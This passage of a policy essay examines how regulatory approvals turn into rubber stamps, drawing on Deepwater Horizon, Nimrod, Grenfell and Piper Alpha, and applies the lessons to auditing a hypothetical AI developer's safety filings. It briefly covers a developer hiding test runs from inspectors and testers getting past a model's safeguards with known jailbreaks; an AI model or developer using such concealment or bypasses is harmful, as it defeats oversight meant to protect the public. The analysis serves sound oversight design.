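Those odds are decent for warrants. The officers in the Utah study filed about ten applications each on average, so the system would probably have caught an officer with a bad habit within those three years. Supervisors could have retrained that officer, and the filings would also have shown which mistakes were common. A single bad warrant can do terrible harm, as it did in Louisville, but the harm usually falls on one household, and catching the habit protects other households later.

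If Tern filed two applications a year, the agency would need ten years to reach a 95% chance of catching a repeated omission, and Tern would have replaced its models several times by then. If six developers each filed two a year, an agency that audited 20% of applications would look closely at two or three a year, too few to learn much about the rest. The bigger problem is that a single release might cause a catastrophe. Discovering afterwards that Tern had left something out would help the agency review the next application, but it would be too late to prevent the harm.

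With so few filings, the agency should audit every high-risk release in depth before it approves it. Even an audit that catches 70% of omissions would miss the rest, so the other substitutes would still matter. Sampling could save effort within each audit, because a single application may rest on thousands of test runs. If an inspector picks 8 of Tern's 40 attempts at random and reads their complete logs, she has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the nine that stopped after two hours. She should choose them after Tern has filed, so that Tern can't tidy up the logs it expects her to read.

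She can sample only the runs that Tern declares. To find a second set of 40 attempts that Tern left off the list, she could compare the declared runs with the company's computing bills, or ask the engineers separately how many they ran.

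## Telling real review from rubber-stamping

A 98% approval rate, like that of Utah's judges for search warrants, doesn't by itself show whether the reviewer is rubber-stamping applications or receiving very good ones.

Suppose a share *q* of applications is unsafe, and reviewers catch a share *d* of those. If they never refuse a safe application, they refuse a share *qd* of all applications, so the approval rate is 1 − *qd*. With *q* = 2% and *d* = 90%, the rate is 1 − 0.02 × 0.9, or 98.2%. With *q* = 5% and *d* = 36%, it is 1 − 0.05 × 0.36, which is also 98.2%. But unsafe applications that get approved make up *q*(1 − *d*) of all applications, which is 0.2% in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

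The table applies this to agencies that each decide 1,000 applications. The third agency reads none of its applications and refuses 18 at random.

| Agency | Unsafe applications received | Unsafe ones refused | Safe ones refused | Approval rate | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of unsafe applications | 20 | 18 | 0 | 98.2% | 2 |
| Catches 36% of unsafe applications | 50 | 18 | 0 | 98.2% | 32 |
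| Refuses at random | 50 | about 1 | about 17 | 98.2% | about 49 |

A strict agency can have a higher approval rate than a lenient one. If developers expect the agency to find faults, they fix them before filing or don't file at all, and *q* falls.

The published approval rate may also leave out most of the unsuccessful applications. England's Building Safety Regulator, which approves work on tall residential buildings, made 340 decisions between 11 May and 1 August 2026 and approved 82%, according to FIS (2026), a trade body for the interiors industry. Another 300 applications never reached a decision because the regulator found them invalid or the applicants withdrew them. Counting those too, it approved about 44%. For refurbishments inside existing buildings, including them lowers the rate from 77% to about 30%. These lower rates are also misleading, because a builder who forgot a document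 can refile within days, and the same project then counts twice.

### Better measures than the approval rate

An agency could start by comparing the plan a developer first filed with the approved version. If the first plan put no limit on how long the model could run unsupervised, and the approved version has a limit of one hour, the review changed something important. But reviewers who want to look busy can demand trivial changes, and a developer can leave in an obvious fault for them to find. Comparing the versions also can't reveal faults the reviewers missed.

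Withdrawals can help show whether a review was real if the agency records what happened just before them. If Tern withdraws its plan two days after the agency requests the logs of all 40 break-in attempts, the request probably prompted the withdrawal. But Tern might have withdrawn because a better model was ready, and the agency would rarely know the reason.

Time and staff per application can show that reviews were too short to be real, as they did in Utah. They are less useful for long reviews, because an application can wait in a queue for 20 weeks and then get one afternoon of an engineer's time. Recording hours worked instead of weeks elapsed would help, although a reviewer can spend many hours on an application without reading it carefully.

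Two teams could also review the same application without talking to each other, and comparing the faults they find gives an estimate of how many both missed. Matching verdicts mean little, because two teams that approve everything always agree. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults in Tern's application and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which would put the total at about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they missed about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the teams miss faults independently. If neither team has an engineer who would question Tern's two-hour limit, both will tend to miss the same faults, and the estimate will be too low.

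Planted errors measure *d* most directly, because whoever planted them knows how many there are. The *British Medical Journal* put nine major errors into research papers and sent the papers to about 600 of its reviewers, who found about three each on average. An AI agency could do the same with an old application, for example by deleting the record of the nine attempts that Tern cut short and seeing whether anyone asks for the logs. It would need a fair number of tests, because if reviewers found 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. A good score also wouldn't show that reviewers can find a kind of error nobody thought to plant.

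Failures after approval matter most to the public, and for common harms they are a good measure of how well reviewers do their job. For rare disasters they are almost useless, because a bad reviewer can go decades without one. In both of the next two cases, people had concluded from a long track record that nothing was wrong.

### The oil-spill plans before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil then escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which was drilling the well, had filed a spill response plan, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, had approved it.

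BP last revised its 582-page *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* in June 2009. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, the plan listed a professor who had died in 2005 as a wildlife expert, gave wrong phone numbers for other experts, and included walruses, sea otters and seals among the local animals.

BP's plan was similar to those of other large oil companies. Congress obtained five companies' plans and discussed them at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010). The Response Group, a contractor, had written all five. Representative Ed Markey, who chaired the hearing, said they were 90% identical. Four mentioned walruses, which he said had not lived in the Gulf for three million years, and three gave a phone number for the dead professor. Joe Barton, the committee's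 senior Republican, defended the companies' expertise but agreed that a 500-page cookie-cutter plan was not the answer.

Some of the copying was reasonable. The companies relied on the same clean-up contractor and the same store of dispersant in Mississippi, so accurate plans would have had a lot in common. The section on blowouts is harder to excuse. BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips all promised, in the same words, to "assemble a team of technical experts" if the crew couldn't shut off the well. IADC's *BP's Role* reports that BP had no tested way to stop a blowout at that depth except to drill a relief well, which takes months. BP had also claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, almost ten times the highest estimate of what the well was leaking, but the contractors were soon overwhelmed.

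In *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar*, three senior Interior Department officials, Lewis, Kendall and Suh (2010), examined how the spill plans had passed review. Some reviewers said they checked that the required sections were there, not that the contents were accurate. They didn't verify the calculations of the worst possible spill. Inspectors didn't confirm before inspections that outside contractors' equipment existed, and some reviewers may not have been qualified for the work. The Gulf office had to review about 170 plans, many over 500 pages long, every two years, an average of one plan about every three working days.

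Hardly anyone else could have caught the mistakes. The Coast Guard would have to carry out the plans in an emergency but often didn't review them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up after the disaster, found that MMS did not invite public comment or let the public read the plans after approving them. Louisiana fishermen therefore had no chance to point out that the walruses mentioned in the plans don't live in the Gulf of Mexico.

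The walruses were an accidental test of the reviewers, similar to planting errors in a plan to see whether anyone catches them. They appeared in at least four approved plans, so it seems that no reviewer noticed them or thought them worth correcting. The reviewers also hadn't verified the equipment. If they had, the walruses would prove little, because a busy engineer might sensibly skip the wildlife and study the equipment.

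Reviewers at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) could have known to ask BP how it would cap a deepwater blowout. MMS approved BP's permit on 6 April 2010, two weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Soraghan (2010), a reporter for Greenwire, found that an environmental assessment for a Shell project had described the difficulty of capping such a blowout ten years before.

A better review of the spill plan might have shortened the leak, which lasted 87 days. A reviewer who asked BP to show the equipment it would use to cap a well a mile under water would have discovered that there wasn't any, and BP could have started building it before the spill. A better review would not have prevented the explosion itself, which the National Commission traced to mistakes by BP and two of its contractors.

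### The Nimrod safety case

Like a spill plan, a safety case can be approved without real review, even though it gives an explicit argument and evidence rather than a list of promises. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) describes how the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

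The most likely cause was fuel that escaped during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The safety case covered a fire in that part of the aircraft and rated it improbable. When BAE delivered its work, about 40% of the hazards it had identified were still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought a good one would have prevented the accident. People who already assume an aircraft is safe tend to treat its safety case as paperwork, and Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

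This example should worry anyone who wants AI developers to file safety cases, because the arrangement seemed sound, with a list of hazards, the manufacturer's own engineers and an outside adviser. Simple checks would still have exposed the problem. Somebody could have counted the open hazards in an hour, and a record of QinetiQ's reading time would have shown that it spent none on the reports.

The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009. In April 2010 it opened a new authority to regulate military aviation. One of the four rejected recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases", as UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records. The name matters because someone writing a safety case starts from the conclusion that the aircraft is safe, instead of looking for dangers as the writer of a risk case would.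 Haddon-Cave also wanted the documents to be short and "home-grown", according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, whereas BP's plan was neither short nor home-grown.

### Building control before the Grenfell fire

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, burned on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. Builders had recently covered it with panels that had a highly flammable plastic core. The work needed approval from Kensington and Chelsea Council's building control department, which had to check it against national regulations.

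According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, the *Phase 2 Report* of September 2024, the need for approval should have ensured that somebody found errors in the design and materials before work began, but it did not. The inquiry found that the council's surveyor was overworked, inadequately trained and poorly informed about the danger of the type of cladding panel used. In *The Council's response to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report*, Kensington and Chelsea accepted that its building control had lacked professional competence.

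The council argued that it had approved the plans on condition that the outside walls met the official fire guidance. But nobody had put this condition in writing, and some of the surveyor's notes had been destroyed under a policy of "weeding" old files, according to a summary of the findings by the law firm Beale & Co. Without good records, nobody can count the changes a reviewer asked for or learn which surveyors miss problems.

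Beale & Co also note that the inquiry criticised a habit, common among designers across the industry, of trying to get designs past building control instead of making sure they were safe. Designers treated approval as proof that the panels were acceptable, while an overworked surveyor could assume that specialists had already checked them. Government testing of AI could lead to the same reliance on others' checks if a developer cut back its own testing because officials were going to examine the model anyway.

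### The Building Safety Regulator

Parliament responded with a much stricter system. Since October 2023, anyone who wants to build or alter a block of flats in England that is at least 18 metres or seven storeys high has needed the Building Safety Regulator's approval before work starts, a stage called gateway 2. Most large projects need approval again when the work is finished, at gateway 3. For a new building, this comes before residents move in.

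Before the new Building Safety Regulator set up a specialist team, the Innovation Unit, in August 2025, it approved only 39% of straightforward new-build applications (FIA, *Gateway 2 Approvals Rise to 82% Reports Building Safety Regulator*, 2026). In November 2025 it approved only 32% of applications to repair existing buildings, and decisions took 44 weeks, against a legal target of eight. Many of the repairs were to remove the kind of cladding that had burned at Grenfell, so residents had to keep living with the danger while they waited. AI developers would face the same problem if they needed approval for an update that closed a security hole.

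The figures have since changed. The Building Safety Regulator approved 67% of the applications it decided in the 12 weeks to 29 March 2026. In the 12 weeks to 1 November it approved 92%, including 93% of those for repairs to existing buildings, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026).

Refusals fell from 33% to 8%, which could mean that the regulator succeeded in making applications safer or that it began to rubber-stamp them. Under the formula, the refusal rates are consistent with both. If reviewers caught 90% of unsafe applications throughout, the unsafe share fell from about 37% to 9%. If the unsafe share stayed at 37%, the reviewers' detection rate fell from 90% to about 22%. The regulator may also have refused many safe buildings at first because their paperwork was incomplete.

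Decent evidence supports the hopeful explanation. The Building Safety Regulator has published more guidance and talks to applicants more, and it reports that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster, which gives builders a reason to prepare them well. Other changes raise the approval rate without making any building safer. The regulator reported in November 2025 that many approvals were "approval with requirements", which lets a builder settle some details later. The regulator also rejects poor applications as invalid before they can count as refusals.

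More worryingly, the regulator had a target of approving 65% of applications for external repairs by the end of 2026, according to FIA's *Building Safety Regulator Gateway 2 Approvals Continue to Rise* (2026). Targets for speed or application quality would make sense, but a reviewer can meet an approval target just by approving more. Ministers also want many more homes built, and the regulator now advertises how many it has "unlocked".

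Evidence from after approval would be better, but there isn't much yet. No new building that passed gateway 2 has reached its final assessment at gateway 3. The regulator is expanding its site inspections and plans to publish figures on enforcement, which should show how often builders depart from approved designs. This information won't show whether the designs were safe, so someone should also recheck a random sample of approvals.

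A surge in applications is already testing how the regulator copes with pressure. Builders filed 64 applications for high-rise projects in September 2026, just before a new levy took effect, compared with 17 in July. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) now publishes the number of people working on applications, so outsiders can see whether staffing keeps up. If the September applications go through as easily as the others with far fewer staff per application, the 92% figure will look less impressive.

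### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry is the usual example of a safety-case regime that works. On 6 July 1988 explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the month before and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, judged such inspections superficial. In 1990 he recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Since November 1995 every installation in British waters has needed a safety case accepted by the HSE in order to operate.

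*Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, contains the best-known evidence in favour. Between 2004 and 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both, so better companies choosing Europe can't easily explain the gap.

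It is still a weak test of safety cases, because European waters include Norway's, where the regulator supervises closely but doesn't accept safety cases in the British way. Also, most offshore deaths come from accidents such as falls and dropped loads, which have different causes from a blowout. Before it exploded, Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an accident that made a worker miss work.

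Britain hasn't had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but that could be luck. Suppose that without safety cases there would be one every 20 years on average. The chance of none in the 31 years since November 1995 would be e^(−31/20), or about 21%. Other reforms also came at the same time. From 1989, for example, the government required emergency valves on the kind of pipelines that had fed the Piper Alpha fire, which would have made platforms safer even if nobody had read the safety cases.

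The HSE's own inspections are more informative, because the inspectors went looking for failures instead of waiting for them. Between 2004 and 2007 they visited nearly 100 installations and found poorly maintained safety equipment on many, although the HSE had accepted safety cases for all of them. So acceptance didn't guarantee that a platform matched its safety case. But the HSE published the embarrassing results, pressed companies to improve, and reported considerable progress in 2009. MMS had no comparable programme for its spill plans.

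The evidence suggests that the British system as a whole is better than the one it replaced, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement came from reviewing the documents. An AI law that required safety cases but didn't provide for inspectors might omit the more useful part of the system.

### Why reviews turn into rubber stamps

Inquiries into these cases blame some of the same things, though not every cause appears in every case.

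| Cause | Cases that support it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Gulf spill plans | The companies really did share contractors and equipment |
| Dependence on the applicant | Nimrod, Grenfell, Boeing 737 MAX | Every reviewer relies on the applicant for some facts |
| Deadlines and workload | Gulf spill plans, Grenfell | The Building Safety Regulator missed its deadlines but kept refusing applications |
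| No power or will to refuse | Gulf spill plans, Grenfell, Nimrod | Inquiries can document powers much more easily than motives |
| Approval of paper without inspection | Gulf spill plans, accepted offshore safety cases | An inspector visited Piper Alpha a month before it exploded |

The first cause has the least support, because only the spill plans show it clearly. Copying is probably a symptom of shallow review. If reviewers check only that a section exists, the cheapest way to pass is to buy one that has passed before. Developers could copy AI safety plans too, particularly if they draft them with the same few language models. An agency can find copied passages in seconds with ordinary software, but it would still need an engineer to judge whether a copied safeguard suits the model under review.

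Lack of time made the problem worse. Requests to change drilling permits at the New Orleans office rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009, and Lewis and colleagues found that the Gulf offices had too few engineers to review permits properly. MMS had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf, roughly the same number of inspectors as in 1985, when far less of the drilling was in deep water. But the Nimrod's adviser didn't use the time it had, so more time wouldn't have saved the aircraft.

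MMS and Kensington Council both had the legal power to refuse approval but didn't use it. Regulatory capture may be part of the reason, since MMS also collected the government's drilling revenue and had been through ethics scandals. Operators could also look for a more willing reviewer. Even during the suspension of deepwater drilling after the spill, one operator asked a district office for special permission, was told to wait, and then got it from a different office. Assigning each application to one named reviewer would prevent this.

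Failure to check plans against what companies actually do is the problem with the most evidence. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2010, one witness criticised the lack of follow-up on how companies carried out their approved plans. The offshore safety cases show that the same gap between plans and practice can occur in a much better system.

All of this evidence is biased because governments mostly hold inquiries after disasters. ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips had plans much like BP's and no blowout that spring, and their plans were scrutinized only because of BP's accident. Many approved plans in industries that haven't had a disaster may be just as bad. The presence of a fault before a disaster therefore doesn't show how much the fault raised the risk. Finding that out requires inspections or random rechecks of ordinary approvals.

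An AI agency could do some of this cheaply by testing one promise from an approved plan without warning. Tern claims that when an account gets past its filters, it can cut that account off within an hour. An official could open an account under another name, have a tester get past the filters at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and time Tern's response.

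## What an approval says, and what it does in law

If an official tests Tern at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and Tern cuts the account off in 50 minutes, she learns only that Tern kept that promise that night. An approval based on a hundred such checks would still be limited, but many people would read it as "this model is safe". A law can reduce the confusion by specifying which statement the reviewer is making. The table gives four options.

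| Statement | Existing example | What it would tell Tern's customers |
|---|---|---|
| The papers are complete | FDA registration of a factory that makes medical devices | Tern filed every document the law requires |
| No objection was found | FDA "no questions" letter about a food ingredient | The agency read Tern's evidence and saw no reason to step in |
| The stated requirements are met | FDA clearance of a medical device | The model passed a known list of tests |
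| The reviewer vouches for the product | Recommendation by NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments | The agency thinks people should use the model |

Any of these could allow Tern to launch on the same day, so the launch itself doesn't tell a customer which one Tern received.

The FDA carefully distinguishes approving something from registering it or raising no questions about it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number* (2012) provides that registering a factory "does not in any way denote approval of the establishment or its products". Similarly, a food company that considers an ingredient generally recognised as safe can send the FDA its evidence. The agency may reply with a letter stating that it has no questions "at this time" about the company's conclusion, but the conclusion remains the company's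 own. A buyer who skims the letter could easily miss this, and the company has no commercial reason to point it out.

### Disclaimers for shares, devices and Chinese AI

An American company that wants to sell new shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gives investors a prospectus. SEC staff often send the company detailed questions and make it rewrite parts of the document. Even so, the prospectus cover must carry a warning, and *Forepart of Registration Statement and Outside Front Cover Page of Prospectus*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides model wording. One version states that neither the SEC nor any state regulator "has approved or disapproved of these securities" or "passed upon the adequacy or accuracy" of the prospectus, and that any "representation to the contrary is a criminal offense."

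The rule behind the warning dates from 1933. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* (2019), nobody may treat a registration as a finding that the documents are accurate, or tell a buyer that the SEC has approved the shares. Under a companion section from 1934, also headed *Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code, the regulator's "failure to act" doesn't count as approval either. An AI law that let a developer launch if the regulator hadn't answered within 60 days would need a similar clause. Otherwise Tern could advertise that the government had examined its model and raised no concerns, even if nobody had reviewed it.

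Roosevelt (1933) gave the reason for the disclaimer in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*. The public had lost a lot of money to dishonest sellers, but he thought the government should avoid "any action which might be construed as approving or guaranteeing" that new securities were sound. He told reporters that the bill provided "publicity rather than any guaranty", and that he wanted to stop people from misreading what a company's filing meant. Joseph Kennedy (1934), the SEC's first chairman, told an audience that the government could require companies to answer questions under oath but couldn't guarantee that the answers were true.

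This disclaimer accurately reflects the SEC's powers. The SEC can only require a company to disclose its problems. If a company admits in its prospectus that it has no customers and will probably fail, the SEC can't block the sale on the ground that the shares are a bad investment.

The disclaimer for medical devices has a different reason. Many devices reach the American market through clearance, a lighter process than full approval. The FDA's *Premarket Notification* explains that the applicant must show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. So clearance can mean only that a new device is no worse than an older one that never had a full safety review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (1977) therefore provides that clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company that suggests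 otherwise is guilty of misbranding, which is illegal.

Reviewers of AI models might make the same kind of comparison, because it would be much easier to find that Tern's new model is no more dangerous than its last one than to find that it is acceptably safe. But if five models in a row each pass as "about as risky as the previous one", the fifth could be far more dangerous than the first. A law that allows such comparisons should require the reviewer to name the earlier model and say whether anyone ever fully reviewed it.

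When the Cyberspace Administration of China published its first list of registered blockchain services in 2019, it said that registration only recorded information about a service, did not endorse the company or its product, and could not be used for commercial purposes. For AI, China has emphasized showing the registration to users. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to display their filing number prominently, with a link to the public record. An April 2024 notice tells companies that offer generative AI apps to show the name and filing number of the model they use.

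A filing number helps Chinese users check that a service is legal, but it doesn't show what the regulator tested, or whether it spent more time on the model's ability to help hackers or on its answers about politics. The number also means more than a registration number normally would. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". Loesel works for a free-market think tank and argues against American licensing, but his description fits how the filing works in practice.

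### When an approval blocks an injury claim

American states let injured people sue a company for carelessness or for selling a defective product. Congress can override, or "preempt," these state laws, and a federal agency's approval sometimes has this effect. Whether it does depends partly on what the agency states in the approval, as two cases against the device maker Medtronic show.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 after her Medtronic pacemaker failed, probably because of a defective wire. The FDA had cleared the wire as equivalent to older ones. Medtronic argued that this clearance protected it from her lawsuit, because a 1976 law bars states from adding to federal safety requirements for devices or imposing different ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue. The FDA had compared the wire with older products but had not required any particular design.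 Such reviews took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full approval. The FDA had also told Medtronic that clearance was not an endorsement of the wire's safety, which helped Lohr's case, though patients may never have seen that statement.

Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic catheter burst in an artery near his heart. The FDA had fully approved the catheter after reviewing its design, label and manufacturing, and Medtronic couldn't make changes that affected safety without permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the 1976 law blocked his claim, because a jury that decided the catheter should have been designed differently would in effect be imposing a requirement that conflicted with the FDA's. Patients can still sue if a company breaks the FDA's requirements, for example by using a weaker material than the approved one.

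Drugs also need full approval, but that didn't protect the manufacturer in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The court upheld an award to Diana Levine, a musician who lost her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug went wrong. Congress had never written a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices. The manufacturer had also been free to strengthen its warning without waiting for the FDA, so it couldn't claim that federal law had stopped it from doing what the jury thought it should have done. Makers of generic drugs, however, have to copy the original label, and in 2011 the court blocked claims that they should have used a stronger warning.

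| Case | What the FDA had decided | Could the patient sue over the design or warning? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* (1996) | The device was equivalent to older ones | Yes |
| *Riegel* (2008) | This particular design was approved | No |
| *Wyeth* (2009) | The drug and its label were approved, but the maker could add warnings | Yes |

The judges also disagreed about policy. In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the injured patient but not the people the device has helped, so it tends to overlook the benefits the FDA weighed. In *Wyeth*, Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that the FDA had to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers knew more about their own products, especially after new risks appeared. He added that lawsuits can uncover dangers the agency missed.

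Stevens's argument is stronger for AI. Tern can watch how people use its model every day, while the reviewer may have seen the model for only a few weeks. If approval protected Tern from claims, Tern would have less reason to look for new dangers, and people injured by the model would have to bear the cost. Scalia's argument matters most when the reviewer has dictated a safeguard. If the agency requires one filter and forbids Tern to replace it without permission, it would be unfair to make Tern pay for not using a better one when an attacker gets past it. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by letting developers strengthen their safeguards without asking, which would leave little reason to block claims.

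### How California dropped its liability shield

Early versions of California's SB 813 would have made private certification a strong protection in court. The bill then called the certifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the protection in the March 2025 version as close to total immunity. The table shows how that protection shrank.

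| Version of SB 813 | What happens if somebody sues Tern over injuries caused by its model |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Tern wins if the model was certified at the time, unless its misconduct was intentional |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that Tern took due care, but the injured person can rebut this with evidence |
| Signed in September 2026 | The fact that an audit took place is evidence, but doesn't decide the case |

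The March version also protected businesses that used a certified system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family can recover nothing from the company or the developer. A company in that position would be better off not investigating, because its findings might later make its conduct look intentional. The committee also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards, because their certificates would be so valuable.

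Supporters of the bill, including a group of academics, thought it would encourage developers to meet demanding standards that experts could update faster than a government agency could. This was reasonable, since certification was voluntary and developers needed a reason to seek it. But the Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, pointed out that a company could already show a court that it had followed a good standard. The bill's legal protection would have mattered most when the standard was bad, because it would have protected companies that followed it.

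The signed law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. It stays close to the usual American rule, under which courts generally let a company point to its compliance with safety regulations, but a jury can still find the product defective. Under the signed text that GovBuddy reproduces, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause refers only to whether an audit "has been performed", not to its result. So Tern could bring up an audit that found its monitoring weak, but the injured person's lawyer would certainly want the jury to hear that finding.

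SB 813 also requires the state agency that designates verifiers to publish a prominent statement on its website that its requirements are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few of Tern's customers will ever visit that site. The law doesn't require a similar warning on Tern's product or specifically forbid Tern to suggest that California endorses it, although general laws against misleading advertising would still apply. The rules for shares and devices are stronger because they apply to the company's own statements.

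The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised a related worry in its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). It warned that state designation of a verifier "can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public", even if the verifier isn't very good. It also predicted that companies would feel pressure to buy supposedly voluntary audits in case somebody sued them. The group wanted the law to rule out using the absence of an audit as independent proof of carelessness. The signed text provides only that the law doesn't create liability just because a company failed to follow a standard.

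### Assessments under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act shields verifiers from most claims, but it has no clause on how a favourable assessment affects the developer's liability. Victims' families could therefore still sue Tern if its model caused a disaster a month after its verifier had called the safeguards adequate. The possibility of a lawsuit gives the developer, which can do the most to reduce the risk, a reason to be careful.

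Tern could still try to rely on the bill's ban on new state obligations for AI developers. In the U.S. House text, the ban covers safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, and applies to any "other requirement" as well as to laws. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court held that "requirements" normally includes the duties that courts enforce in injury cases. So if a jury decided that Tern should have hired better auditors, Tern could argue that the jury had imposed a forbidden requirement.

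That argument would probably fail, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, and the duty to take reasonable care applies to everyone. But Tern's lawyers could spend a year arguing it. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that neither an audit nor an assessment bars a claim for injury, and Trahan's rewrite would be a good opportunity to add it.

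Unfavourable findings could matter more in court than favourable ones, because an injured person's lawyer would show the jury the published report of a weakness. This gives developers a strong reason to fix the weakness, but also to press the verifier to call it a "minor observation".

### Suing the regulator for a wrong approval

People harmed by an approved product can rarely recover money from the agency that approved it. The US government allows some lawsuits over its employees' carelessness, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. In 1973 a Boeing 707 caught fire near Paris and more than 120 people died. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that their families couldn't sue the United States for certifying the aircraft, because deciding how many of the manufacturer's checks to repeat with limited resources was a policy judgment. English law also protects public bodies that give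 approvals. In 1990 the House of Lords held that a council that had approved plans for a house's faulty foundations didn't have to compensate the owner for the house's loss in value.

The US government's protection from lawsuits does not apply when an official has no choice to make. In 1979 a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family claimed that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let the case go ahead because officials had no discretion to skip a required step.

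The same distinction could affect how Congress writes an AI law. Suppose the law requires the agency to rerun at least eight of a developer's tests before approval. If officials approve Tern's model without rerunning any, people harmed by the model may have a case against the government. If the law tells officials only to decide whether testing was "adequate", they almost certainly don't. Precise duties would make reviewers more accountable but would also expose the government to more lawsuits, so legislators who want to protect the Treasury may prefer vague ones. They could instead keep the duties precise and cap the damages.

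### What people think approval means

The best-known evidence comes from Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, who surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults online for a randomised trial published in 2011. Of these, 39% wrongly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% wrongly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The FDA can approve a drug that helps only slightly, and it approves many cancer drugs that can kill patients, because the disease is more dangerous than the drug.

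The trial then tested whether a short explanation would help. Participants chose between two heartburn drugs, one new and one on the market for eight years. Among people who got no explanation, 34% chose the older drug, compared with 53% of those who read that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety. In a similar choice between cholesterol drugs, an explanation raised the share who picked the drug proven to prevent heart attacks from 59% to 71%. Adding direct advice about which kind of drug to ask for made no further difference.

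These effects are large for such a short explanation. But participants read it just before they chose, whereas someone comparing AI services may never open the approval notice. The choices were also hypothetical, and AI customers may not think the way patients do.

Other research suggests that the wording matters and that a routine disclaimer has little effect. In a 2015 experiment by Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues, people who read that the FDA had called a drug a "breakthrough" were more confident that it worked than people who read only the facts about it. The same year, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed studies of the disclaimer on American dietary supplements that the FDA has not evaluated the product's claims, and concluded that it didn't reliably communicate its intended message. One likely reason is that it looks the same on every bottle, so it doesn't help shoppers choose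 between products.

### Government testing in AI publicity

AI developers already mention government testing when they launch models. When Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it said that the American (now CAISI) and British AI safety institutes had tested the model before release. The announcement was accurate but gave none of the institutes' results, which the institutes published about four weeks later. American testers had tried publicly known jailbreaks and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. A customer who saw only the announcement might well have found the testing reassuring.

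The institutes described their role much more modestly. They called their findings preliminary and said they had worked with limited time and resources. When Britain set up its institute in 2023, the government said its tests would not aim to designate any system as "safe". Such statements help journalists and specialists, but they appeared in the institutes' own documents, not beside the developer's claim.

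Anthropic's 2026 statement on the testing of Fable 5 cited a government test in a better way, because readers can ask whether thousands of hours of testing were enough. Officials can also cause the confusion, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did when he spoke of approving Fable 5 even though there was no published standard.

### Can an approval avoid implying endorsement?

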